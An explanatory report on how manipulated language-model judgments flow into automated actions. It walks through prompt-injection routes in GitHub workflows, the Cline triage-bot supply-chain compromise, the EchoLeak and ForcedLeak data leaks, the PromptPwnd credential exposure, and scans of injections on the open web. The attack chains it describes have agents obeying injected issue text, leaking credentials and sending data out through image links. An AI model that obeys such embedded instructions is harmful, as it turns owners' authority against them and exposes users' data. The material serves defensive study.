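# How a manipulated model judgment propagates into downstream automated actions

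## How a model's judgment becomes an automatic action

Many organisations now connect language models to ordinary software. A model reads an email, a support request or a job application and returns a short result, and another program then files the email, pays the refund or drops the applicant from the list. A *judgment* here is any model output that something else relies on, such as a label, score, verdict, summary or choice of tool. A *downstream action* is what software does because of that judgment. If nobody looks at the judgment before the action takes effect, a person who can influence the judgment can also influence the action, often without any permissions on the system that performs it.

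A system that acts automatically on a model's judgment has five parts: an input, a model that reads it, the model's output, a consumer (usually a short script or another service) that picks up the output, and the effect the consumer causes. Much of the danger depends on who can write to the input and whose authority the effect uses. If strangers can write to the input and the effect uses the owner's authority, strangers can cause effects that they otherwise could not.

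### A bot that labels issues

GitHub is a website where programmers host software projects. An issue is a post on a project's page that reports a bug or asks for a feature, and maintainers sort issues with labels. GitHub's automation service, GitHub Actions, runs a series of steps called a workflow whenever a specified event occurs. Many projects use it as their build pipeline, which automatically tests, packages and publishes their software.

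*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a simplified version of a workflow from the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When someone opens an issue, the first job copies the issue's title and body into a prompt that also contains the maintainers' instruction to choose labels, then passes the prompt to Codex. Codex returns a list of labels. A second job reads the list, and a script applies each label to the issue.

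| Part | In the labelling workflow |
| --- | --- |
| Input | The title and body of a new issue |
| Model | Codex, working from the maintainers' prompt |
| Output | A list of labels |
| Consumer | A script in the second job |
| Effect | New labels on the issue, under the workflow's permissions |

Almost anyone can write to this input. According to GitHub's *Creating an issue*, anyone with read access to a repository can open an issue if the project has issues enabled, which includes the general public when the repository is public. Only maintainers can apply labels. In June 2026 GitHub began letting administrators limit new issues to collaborators, but Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026) notes that administrators have to turn this on. The labelling workflow also had a setting for which users could trigger Codex, and it was configured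 to allow everyone.

An access token gives the workflow the authority to carry out the automatic action. GitHub warns that a reusable component inside a workflow can access this token even when the workflow does not explicitly pass it, and advises developers to limit the token's permissions to the minimum. This advice applies the principle of *least privilege*, which means giving each component only the permissions its task needs.

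### Two routes out of the same issue

An outsider can open an issue whose text looks to the model like a further instruction. Codex is an agent, a model with tools, and depending on the configuration those tools may let it edit files or run commands. If Codex follows the outsider's text, it can misuse the tools during the first job, before the workflow has applied any label. Wang and colleagues, who named both routes in their survey of GitHub workflows, call this one *prompt-to-agent*.

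The other route, *prompt-to-script*, needs no misuse of tools. Codex returns a list of labels as it should, but the outsider's text has determined which labels are on it. The script in the second job, which contains no model, then runs as written and applies them.

The routes need different defences because the harm occurs in different places. Taking away Codex's tools would close prompt-to-agent but not prompt-to-script, which only needs the model to return text. Checking the output against a fixed list of labels would keep unexpected text away from the script, but it would not restrict the tools in the first job, and the outsider could still obtain a permitted label that is wrong. How much a wrong label matters depends on what else reads it. One that only sorts a list is a nuisance to correct, but one that another workflow treats as a maintainer's approval is far more useful to an attacker.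 The *blast radius* of a judgment is everything an attacker can change or disclose, directly or through later steps, by influencing that judgment.

Prompt-to-script resembles an older weakness, script injection. GitHub's *Script injections* tells developers to treat fields such as titles and bodies as potentially untrusted, because a workflow may run their contents as code. Script injection requires the attacker's own characters to reach the command, whereas prompt-to-script can work through the meaning of the attacker's text even if none of it is copied. A tool that traces copied strings therefore cannot follow the attacker's influence through the model. Wang and colleagues address this by treating every output of a model as attacker-influenced once an outsider's text has reached its prompt. This overstates the danger when the model would have resisted, but it seems the right default because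 a defender cannot tell in advance when the model will resist.

*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) finds the same pattern beyond GitHub, in web applications that pass model output to a database, a page renderer or a program that fetches web addresses. According to the paper, the model usually carries the attacker's influence to a component that treats model output as safe, rather than creating the weakness itself.

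### Manipulation compared with honest error

The best-known way to manipulate a judgment is *prompt injection*, in which the model follows text as an instruction when its designers meant it to read that text as data. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* attributes the injection to a third party, neither the user nor the AI. Injection is *indirect* when the text arrives in content that the model processes, such as an email, a web page or a GitHub issue. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives an example that involves no tool call. A recruiter has a model score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in one telling the model to approve it. An attack that aims only to change a score, label or finding is *verdict manipulation*.

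An attacker can also manipulate a model without giving it instructions. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) cites published experiments in which researchers got a model to comply with harmful requests it had refused by appending meaningless strings to them. If a model that classifies or scores inputs has the same weakness, an attacker could flip its verdict with an input that contains no recognisable command.

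An attacker can also lie to the model. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a support worker who can grant refunds and a customer who claims that an earlier refund never arrived. A model in that job may reason correctly from a false claim and still issue a refund it shouldn't. A payment record that the customer cannot edit would help prevent this, as would a cap on refunds, but better reading comprehension would help little. In practice, attackers combine these methods. OpenAI reports that the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering, and that one from 2025, written as routine office correspondence, worked in half of the tests with a particular user request.

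Models also make mistakes when no attacker is present, but an attacker can choose which mistakes they make and when. Suppose the labelling bot errs on 2% of ordinary issues. Those errors fall on whichever issues happen to confuse the model, at no particular time and in no particular direction, so the maintainers can estimate the harm from the average. An attacker could instead target a specific issue and get it a specific label the night before a release. The bot's accuracy on ordinary issues therefore doesn't limit what an attacker can achieve.

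An attack is more likely to succeed at least once if it is repeated. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failure. David C sees this as an opportunity for defenders, because an attacker who has to refine an attack may leave a trail of failed tool calls.

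### The confused deputy

The underlying problem predates language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and stored them in a system directory, so the operators gave it a licence to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the billing records were lost.

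Hardy considers and rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler cannot refuse to write to files in other directories, because customers have good reasons to send output there. It cannot refuse to write to the system directory, because some people have legitimate access to it. A ban on writing to the billing file alone would miss the other sensitive files, and someone would have to extend it for every new one. He concludes that the compiler has "authority stemming from two sources", the customer and the operators, and no way to indicate which it is using for a given write. A *confused deputy* is a program with this problem that is tricked into using its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer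 without one for the billing file could not name it as a destination.

The labelling workflow has the same structure. Its instructions and permissions come from the maintainers, but the text it processes comes from whoever opened the issue. The model is the deputy on the prompt-to-agent route, but the script is the deputy on the prompt-to-script route because it has permission to label issues and acts on model output that a stranger may have influenced.

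David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and repeats a rule from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This works well for an assistant that reads strangers' email. But the labelling bot couldn't do its only job if the rule were applied strictly, because the people who open issues generally don't have permission to label them. Anyone who wants such a bot has to give outsiders some influence over labels and keep that influence small.

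### Why the model cannot keep the two apart

Hardy could repair his system because an operating system can be designed to keep two sources of authority separate. Databases allow a similar repair. In SQL injection, a visitor types database commands into a web form. Programmers prevent the attack with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never runs the visitor's text as a command. As David C explains, a language model offers no equivalent. It receives the maintainers' instructions and the stranger's issue as one sequence of text, from which it predicts the next token, or fragment of a word.

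Developers label the parts of that sequence by source, such as the user's words or a tool's output. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested what happens to these labels inside the model. The researchers wrapped identical neutral passages in different role labels and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the model's internal activity. They then ran the classifier on a conversation about gardening. It identified the model's own reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85% under the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the researchers labeled the entire conversation as user text. A passage's style therefore affected the classification more than its label did. Role confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier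 measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

Pant and colleagues argue that training cannot close this gap completely. Words such as "you" and "write" occur in both instructions and data, and a model gives each word the same initial vector wherever it came from. If trusted and untrusted sources are equally likely, the lowest achievable error in guessing the source from any internal representation is ½(1 − TV). TV is the total variation distance between the representation's distributions for trusted and untrusted sources. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap, so any overlap leaves some error. The outsider's text also enters the weighted sums from which the model computes its decisions, including whether to call a tool. Training cannot certify that a decision will stay the same across all encodings of a message, because there are infinitely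 many encodings and training covers a finite number.

The proof is narrower than its conclusion may suggest. The overlap is clear for single words, but Pant and colleagues assume it rather than derive it for the representations deeper in the network, where the model combines words with their context. Their proof rules out guaranteed resistance, but a model could still resist nearly every attack. They also exempt systems that enforce the separation by construction, including those where software outside the model decides which tools may run.

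OpenAI also considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful but do not create a hard security boundary. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes training a model on text in which every instruction and every piece of data has its own typed block. The aim is for the model to carry out only the instructions named in an explicit call. The model still has to learn to respect the blocks, so this gives weaker assurance than a database that does not execute parameters as commands.

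### What counts as review

Because the model may fail, the checks between its judgment and the resulting action matter a great deal. A *guard* is a check outside the model that stops a run or an action, such as a list of permitted users or labels. A *human checkpoint* requires a person to approve an action before it takes effect. Review, in the strict sense, means that a person sees the judgment or the proposed action in time to stop it. For example, OpenAI says that when software in ChatGPT detects that the assistant is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, the software either blocks the transmission or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

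A log that someone reads the next morning does not meet that standard. It may help catch an attacker in the early stages, but by then the script has applied the label or the payment has gone out. A second model that screens the input does not meet it either, because it reads the same attacker's text and returns another judgment. OpenAI reports that such screens usually miss fully developed attacks, since recognising one amounts to recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. A line in the prompt telling the model to ignore injections is weaker still, and Wang and colleagues do not count it as a guard, because the model under attack has to interpret it. Approval can also come too early. A maintainer who clears an issue for the bot to read has reviewed the input but may never see the output.

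### What the evidence can establish

An incident report shows that the full chain from manipulated judgment to automated action occurred in a real system, and what damage it did, but not how often this happens. A researcher's demonstration shows that an attack worked on one version of one product, which the vendor may since have changed. Surveys count how many deployed systems have the dangerous structure. Many of them rely on static analysis, which examines workflow files without running them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their analyser can flag paths that would fail in practice, for instance because a credential is missing, and can overlook paths through complicated scripts.

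Experiments measure the *attack success rate*, which is the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal, and *utility*, which is the share of legitimate tasks that a system still completes with a defence in place. A defence that lowers both may not be worth using. A low success rate against a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of safety because it describes only the attacks tried. Ye and colleagues cite work in which human testers routinely reached 100% against models with nearly perfect scores on safety benchmarks. Proofs can cover every attack at once, provided that the real system satisfies their assumptions. Tests of models cannot show whether the person at a checkpoint will notice a bad action.

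## Real attacks: the false news tweet of 2013 and the Cline release of 2026

Software acted on text written by strangers well before language models existed. Just after 1 pm New York time on 23 April 2013, hackers who had taken over the Twitter account of the Associated Press news agency posted a false report that two explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. The Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported the Syrian government, claimed responsibility. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by about 150 points, or 1%, in roughly two minutes, then regained nearly all of that within a few more minutes as the agency's journalists denied the story.

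News reports said that S&P 500 companies temporarily lost about $136 billion in value. That figure is the brief fall in price multiplied by all of the companies' shares, hardly any of which were traded during the fall. People who sold near the bottom had lasting losses, and those who bought from them gained.

Many people blamed trading programs that scanned news and social media for words such as "explosion". The fall was so fast that these programs probably contributed, but people on trading desks read the same message and could sell within seconds. Other programs react to falling prices without reading any news, and firms that normally stand ready to buy can withdraw their offers when prices move suddenly. One false message from a trusted account moved the market, but the public record does not show how much of the fall came from software that had judged the message's meaning.

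A program that classified the tweet as very bad news classified it correctly, and a check on the sender would have passed because the account was genuine, so the hackers did not need to inject instructions. Waiting for a second source would have helped, but the programs would have lost the speed that made them profitable. Prices recovered quickly because anyone could find out whether the White House had been attacked. Users of the coding tool Cline had no such easy check in February 2026, when someone published an unauthorised version of it.

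### How Cline's triage bot could reach a release

Cline is an open-source coding assistant that runs in editors such as Visual Studio Code or from the command line. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a GitHub workflow in which Anthropic's model Claude read each new issue and wrote a first response. The security researcher Adnan Khan explained in *Clinejection* (2026) how a stranger could use this bot to publish software under Cline's name.

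The maintainers had set the workflow to run for anyone with a GitHub account. The workflow put the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt, and Claude could edit files, fetch web pages and run commands. An attacker therefore needed little more than a GitHub account to give Claude instructions. The company Aikido Security had already publicised the same pattern in its PromptPwnd research. Khan tested the weakness on a copy of the repository with his own Anthropic key. Claude ran his code in every attempt, though he does not say how many he made.

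Control of the triage job alone gave an attacker little, because the maintainers had restricted the job's access token and the only secret within direct reach was the Claude API key. The danger came from a cache that the job shared with the rest of the build pipeline. Workflows often store downloaded components in a cache so that later runs can reuse them. On GitHub, any workflow that runs on a project's default branch can read and write the same cache, even if its maintainers never meant it to use one.

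At about 2 am UTC, Cline's nightly release job restored stored components from the cache and published a preview version of the software. The job held the credentials for three publishing services. An attacker who controlled the triage job could leave altered components in the cache, which the nightly job would then run as code with those credentials within reach. The nightly job contained no model, but it relied on a cache that a model reading strangers' text could write to.

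GitHub does not let a workflow overwrite an existing cache entry, and the triage job lacked permission to delete one. According to Khan, these restrictions gave less protection than they seemed to, because in November 2025 GitHub began discarding old entries as soon as a project's cache exceeded its size limit, instead of once a day. A job that could fill the cache could therefore force out old entries and add its own within minutes. Willison (2026) adds that Cline's triage and nightly workflows stored components under the same cache name. Using different names would not have prevented this, since according to Khan a workflow can write entries under any name.

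The last step of the attack depended on Cline's publishing credentials. Anyone who stole the credentials for nightly releases could also publish production versions through all three services Cline used. Two of these, the Visual Studio Code Marketplace and the similar OpenVSX, distributed its editor extension. Both tie a publishing token to the publisher rather than to a single extension, and the same publisher identity owned the nightly and production extensions. Cline published its command-line tool through the third service, npm, a registry of JavaScript packages. An npm token can be limited to one package, but this made no difference because Cline used the same package for nightly and production versions.

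A defender who listed only the triage job's own permissions would have missed this path. Reachability analysis, which traces everything a component can affect through later steps, is meant to find such paths. Khan himself demonstrated only the first step, in his copy. For the later steps, he relied on GitHub's known behaviour and on a tool he had written and already used in other disclosures.

### From the first report to the unauthorised release

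| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 21 December 2025 | Cline's maintainers add the triage bot |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan files a private report on GitHub and emails Cline's security address |
| 8 January | Khan emails a Cline developer and gets no reply |
| 18 January | Khan messages Cline's chief executive and gets no reply |
| 28 January | An unknown account opens an issue containing injected instructions |
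| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release runs fail in an unusual way |
| 7 February | Khan emails again and receives only a ticket number |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings; Cline removes the bot and replaces credentials |
| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that they hold working Cline credentials, and Khan warns Cline |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked every earlier publishing token |
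| 17 February | Someone publishes an unauthorised version with a token that Cline had not revoked |

The bot was in place for 50 days, and Khan's report was pending for 39 of them. Once he published, Cline fixed the flaw within 30 minutes, according to Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026). The maintainers removed the bot and stopped the publishing jobs from using the cache. Cline later told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable".

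When Cline replaced its credentials, it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The anonymous email of 10 February gave Cline a second chance to notice the mistake, but Cline replied that it had rotated all the credentials and audited every release since 21 December. All 41 npm versions from that period matched the source code, and no unexpected version had appeared on the other two services. The audit could show that nobody had yet published with a stolen token, but it could not rule out that someone had one.

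At 3:26 am Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) records a single change from the previous legitimate version, an added step that installed another program, OpenClaw, on the user's machine. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 am and deprecated the bad one at 11:30 am, about eight hours after it appeared. The attack did not affect Cline's editor extension, which was the main reason Khan's scenario was alarming.

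OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source AI agent that can run commands and read files. An intruder who could send it instructions could have used it to do both on every affected machine, but no published account of the incident reports that this happened. The advisory rates the severity low, and Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* also judges the overall impact low.

StepSecurity, a security company, counted roughly 4,000 downloads during the eight hours, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeated a headline from another blog that presented this figure as a count of developer machines. The number of downloads can differ considerably from the number of developer machines, because build servers and mirrors also download packages,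 and one developer may download a package several times. Microsoft's threat intelligence team saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

### Whether the theft began with the bot

Many retellings state as fact that the intruder got the token by manipulating the triage bot. Snyk wrote that an unknown actor "exploited the same flaw" eight days after Khan's disclosure. That timing cannot be right, because Cline had removed the bot on the day of the disclosure. If the token came through the bot, the intruder took it before the removal and kept it.

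There is good evidence that somebody tried the attack. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, reconstructed events from public archives of GitHub activity. At 03:39 on 28 January, an account named to resemble GitHub's own automation account copied Cline's repository. Twelve minutes later, it opened an issue containing injected instructions on Cline's page. About five minutes later, someone closed the issue and changed its title to "user error".

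Khan had made test commits of his own in early January, so an investigator has to rule out that the traces are his. *Claude Code transcript* (2026), the published working notes of the same investigation, lists two different addresses for receiving data from a compromised machine. One appears in a commit from Khan's test account, the other in a comment of 26 January in a repository owned by the lookalike account. The different addresses suggest that a second person was preparing two days before the issue appeared. The notes do not establish whether that person published the package.

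Three days after the issue, the nightly jobs began to fail. Khan, who had been checking Cline's public logs in case someone exploited the flaw, recognised a failure that his own tool causes when it doesn't install properly. He concluded that someone had tampered with the cache, perhaps with that tool. He called it "unclear" whether they had come in through the triage bot, though he considered that the most obvious path. He only presumed that the same actor had published the 17 February release, and he acknowledged that it might have been another researcher who tampered with the cache.

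This evidence does not include a log of the bot's run on 28 January showing that Claude obeyed the issue and that the job then wrote to the cache. It also does not connect the lookalike account to the use of the token on 17 February. The advisory and the letters from Cline that Khan reproduced contain neither the log nor the connection. The advisory refers to "a compromised npm publish token" but does not explain how it was compromised. The token was exposed because the nightly job could reach it, so Cline's description of it as exposed does not establish who took it or how.

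The attacker still most probably got in through the bot. The anonymous email of 10 February claimed working npm credentials, and a week later someone used such a credential. An unrelated theft, for instance from a maintainer's laptop, would have had to coincide with the issue, the failed jobs and the email, all within two weeks. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* records that the actor "reportedly" exploited the bot. That wording is about right, because the flaw, the attempt and the misuse of the token are established, but it is only inferred that the attempt produced the token.

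If the inference is correct, Cline's delay in answering Khan made the attack possible. Removing the bot at any time in the 27 days between his first report and the issue of 28 January would have prevented it.

### Why approval rules did not contain the damage

After the disclosure, Cline told Khan that its "maintainer approval requirements on production release flows" had helped to reduce exposure. These requirements put a human checkpoint on the production job, which also didn't use the shared cache. Both precautions protected that job, but the unauthorised version did not pass through it.

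A registry such as npm publishes any package that arrives with a valid token for it, regardless of which machine sent it or whether a maintainer approved anything on GitHub. Cline's approval rule covered only one way of publishing. The nightly job had equivalent authority to publish but needed no approval, because someone would have had to be awake at 2 am to approve each preview build. Anyone who obtained the job's token could publish without going through GitHub.

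Cline's maintainers had set up a trusted publishing process for npm, but Endor Labs inferred from the package's metadata that the attacker had bypassed it with a long-lived token. A stronger process gives little protection while an older credential still works. After the incident, Cline moved npm publishing to OpenID Connect, where the registry accepts a short-lived credential issued to a particular workflow run, so a stolen credential soon expires. An intruder already running code inside the publishing job could still misuse the job's authority during that run, so it also mattered that Cline had stopped those jobs from reading the cache.

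Khan recommended separate publisher identities and package names for nightly versions. With these in place, a stolen nightly token could have damaged only nightly versions. He also advised removing the triage bot's ability to run commands or change files, since it only needed to read the repository and make a few calls to GitHub.

Attackers had reached publishing credentials through build pipelines before, with no model involved. Snyk compares Cline with a December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a company that makes computer-vision software. The attackers exploited a misconfigured GitHub workflow to insert code into the pipeline, which led to the release of malicious packages. The bot at Cline made entry easier. An outsider normally has to get code in front of the pipeline, for example by proposing a change to the project, but at Cline an issue title was enough.

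### Other attacks on automated readers

The Cline case is unusual because it ended in confirmed harm. In most other cases up to December 2026, investigators have found the attacker's text but no system that acted on it.

The clearest examples come from malware. *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (The Hacker News, 1 September 2026) describes an attack by the group on a target in Ukraine. The group put a request for help with a nuclear weapon in a comment inside a malicious script, where it has no effect when the script runs. According to the security company ESET, the comment is meant to trigger the safety training of a model analysing the script, so that the model refuses to read the rest. In June 2026, researchers had found a similar trick in a group of poisoned Python packages, with fake weapons instructions near the start of the file.

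This attack tries to prevent a verdict, whereas the CV in the earlier example was meant to get a favourable one. Its effect depends on the software that receives the model's answer. If that software holds back every file the model has not cleared, a refusal delays the attacker, but if it holds back only the files the model has flagged, a refusal lets the malware through. The security company Socket warned that in weak pipelines such text could make the model refuse, or classify the file before the scanner reaches the malicious part. Real attackers evidently think the trick is worth trying, though the report does not identify a scanner that it defeated.

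Other attackers have written instructions to the model itself. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes scripts that the company's researchers found on its own hosting platform in March 2026, with hidden instructions meant to sway its AI detection. In December 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a scam page selling "military glasses" with hidden text that told an AI ad reviewer to approve it. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published the following March, describes a page with 24 separate injection attempts, hidden and encoded in different ways so that one might get through if a filter caught the rest. The researchers headline the scam page as the first real-world bypass of AI ad review, but they also write that they know of no confirmed success against a deployed reviewer, so it is better described as an attempted bypass.

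Unit 42 found several pages designed to make an agent buy a subscription or follow a payment link. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text intended to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The presence of these instructions does not show that any agent paid.

In a confirmed attack in August 2025, according to Snyk, malicious versions of Nx, a package of tools for programmers, started the AI coding assistants already installed on developers' machines, with their permission prompts switched off, and used them to look for credentials. The attacker's code was already running on those machines, so nobody had to mislead a model to get in. The case therefore shows more about how useful an agent's permissions are to an attacker than about manipulated judgments.

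### Counting attempts on the open web

Scans of public web pages give some idea of how often people attempt prompt injection. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. After removing harmless matches such as tutorials and news articles, they were left with 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages. These pages belonged to 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the crawl, or about one in 87,000.

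Site owners had placed about 81% of these injections themselves, and most of the text was not criminal. Results from two more search services brought the total to 15,387. The researchers sorted these injections by apparent purpose and assigned some of them more than one.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
| --- | --- |
| Disrupt the model's work, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Forbid the reuse of personal or copyrighted content | 4,093 |
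| Reveal whether the visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Extract secrets or hidden instructions | 13 |

The promotional group includes 48 injections on behalf of job candidates, and the disruptive group includes 157 meant to make a system run commands. These injections matter more than their small share suggests because they target hiring systems and customer-support agents that may act on what they read.

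Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work by having 13 models summarise affected pages in four formats, over 5,200 trials. Compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received a page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% in formats that preserved the page's structure, which presumably helps a model identify that a sentence comes from a hidden comment or a footer. The models were writing summaries, so the trials do not show how often an agent with tools would act on the injections.

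The method is also more likely to find crude attacks. The researchers found that 99% of the injections try to override the model's task outright, but they had searched for phrases that do this. An injection written as routine office correspondence, like the one OpenAI reported from 2025, would probably contain none of those phrases, so the 8% would not include it.

For *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google searched the same public archive, using its Gemini model to sort the matches and people to check the results. Its researchers found pranks, attempts to influence search results and efforts to keep AI agents away. Few injections tried to steal data, and those were unsophisticated. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google published no counts, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or thousands. The archive also leaves out most social media.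 Google expects attacks to become more common and sophisticated as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint published evidence of live injections in the same week.

Unit 42's own detections suggest a more serious threat. It classed 14.2% of attacker intents as data destruction and 9.5% as attempts to get past AI content moderation, and concluded that attackers are "actively" weaponising the technique. In the sample of Khodayari and colleagues, attempts to run commands of any kind made up about 1%. The categories differ, and a security company's detections over-represent malicious sites, so both findings can be accurate. Neither measures the chance that a particular company's email assistant or triage bot will be attacked this month. None of these scans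 covered mail, support tickets or private repositories.

Incident reports cannot fill that gap, because they cover only attacks that somebody noticed. Conditions favoured discovery in the Cline case because the project's logs were public, an archive had kept the issue after its title changed, Khan was watching, and the intruder installed a well-known, easily recognized program. By contrast, a scam advertisement that gets past an AI reviewer looks like any other approved advertisement. Confirmed cases of verdict manipulation may therefore be scarce as much because it is hard to detect as because it rarely works.

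Failed attempts are even less visible. If Claude had ignored the issue of 28 January, the public record of that morning would have shown much the same thing, a strange issue that someone closed within minutes. Nobody has counted how many other triage bots received a similar issue and labelled it as spam.

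## Researchers' demonstrations against products in use

Researchers built most of the complete chains on public record, because few real attacks on automated judgments have come to light. Typically, a researcher finds a way to manipulate a product, shows that the harmful action follows, reports it privately to the vendor, and publishes once the vendor has had time to respond. Such a demonstration proves that the chain is possible in one configuration, but not that it is common or has harmed anyone.

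Most of these researchers work for companies that sell security products, and a striking disclosure is good advertising. The main technical findings in their reports are usually reliable, since the vendor of the affected product has often confirmed them and released a fix. Claims that a finding is the first of its kind, or that it affects many companies, deserve more caution.

### Deleting a database through antivirus software

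The pattern also occurs in software without a language model. In 2024, Tomer Bar and Shmuel Cohen of the security company SafeBreach showed that a stranger could make antivirus software delete a legitimate database. The products they tested, from Microsoft and Kaspersky, recognise some malware by a signature, a short sequence of bytes found in known malicious files. The sequence is harmless on its own, and a stranger can often get it into a company's files, for instance by registering on a website under a name that contains it. The website stores the name in its database. The antivirus program then finds the signature there, classifies the database file as malware and deletes it.

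The attacker had no permission to delete anything on the server, so the attack relied on the antivirus program, which needs that permission to remove malware. Microsoft released a fix in 2023, the researchers found a way around it, and Microsoft released another. Kaspersky regarded the behaviour as part of its product's design. If the program quarantined suspicious files instead of deleting them, an administrator could restore the database, and the attack would cause an outage rather than a permanent loss.

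### Sending confidential data out

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that an outsider could use Copilot to extract confidential data by sending an employee one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack step by step.

The email stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question that it seemed relevant to. Copilot then retrieved it along with internal documents and read them all in one prompt. Aim Labs had written the email's instructions as if they were an ordinary request to the human recipient, which got them past the classifier Microsoft used to detect injections. As instructed, Copilot picked out the most sensitive details in its prompt and put them into a web address in its answer.

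The attack worked even though Copilot could not send emails by itself. The address was that of an image, so the chat window tried to load the image as soon as the answer appeared, and that request carried the data to the attacker's server. Two more safeguards should have prevented this. Microsoft's software removed external links from answers, but it did not recognize one of the ways to write a link. The chat window loaded images only from approved sites, but these included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. The employee would have seen a broken image at most, and the attacker had written in the email that Copilot should not mention the email.

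Aim Labs called the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything, although they did have to use Copilot. The route was closer to prompt-to-script than to prompt-to-agent. Copilot used the employee's access to read internal files, and the chat window, which is ordinary software, sent the data out.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, which required no action from customers, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone "weaponized" prompt injection to extract data from a production system, although by their own account only the researchers did so.

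According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming external content, which closes the channel that Aim Labs used. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep external messages out of Copilot's prompt in some contexts. This goes further because the outsider's text never reaches the model, but Copilot then can't use external mail that would have improved its answer. Reddy and Gujral also recommend tagging external text and instructing the model not to obey it. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, a passage's style mattered more than its label, which suggests that tags alone would give weak protection.

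In September 2025 Noma Security disclosed a similar chain, ForcedLeak, in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. Companies can put a Salesforce form for prospective customers on their website, and anyone can fill it in. The researchers wrote instructions in the form's description field. When an employee later asked the agent about the new enquiry, the agent looked up other customer records and put them into the address of an image. Salesforce also had a list of approved sites, but one domain on it had expired, and the researchers bought it for about $5. Salesforce has since regained the domain and begun enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents' output, so an attacker can no longer make the agent send records to an address of their choice. But text from the form still reaches the model, so a stranger might still influence what the agent tells the employee.

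### Running code and taking credentials

In December 2025, Aikido Security described a weakness that Cline's maintainers introduced into their project later that month. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* reports a test on Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent. A workflow in the Gemini CLI project passed the title and body of each new issue to a Gemini model, which sorted the issues. The model had tools to view, edit and comment on issues. The same job held an API key, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could change issues and pull requests (proposed code changes).

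Daelman made a private copy of the project with test credentials and opened an issue containing hidden instructions. The model responded by publishing two of the credentials in the text of the issue, where anyone could read them. It needed only a triage tool to do this, so restricting a triage bot to triage tools doesn't protect secrets that the bot can read. The workflow's developers had guarded against script injection by passing the issue's text in variables, which keeps it from running as a command, but the model still read the text.

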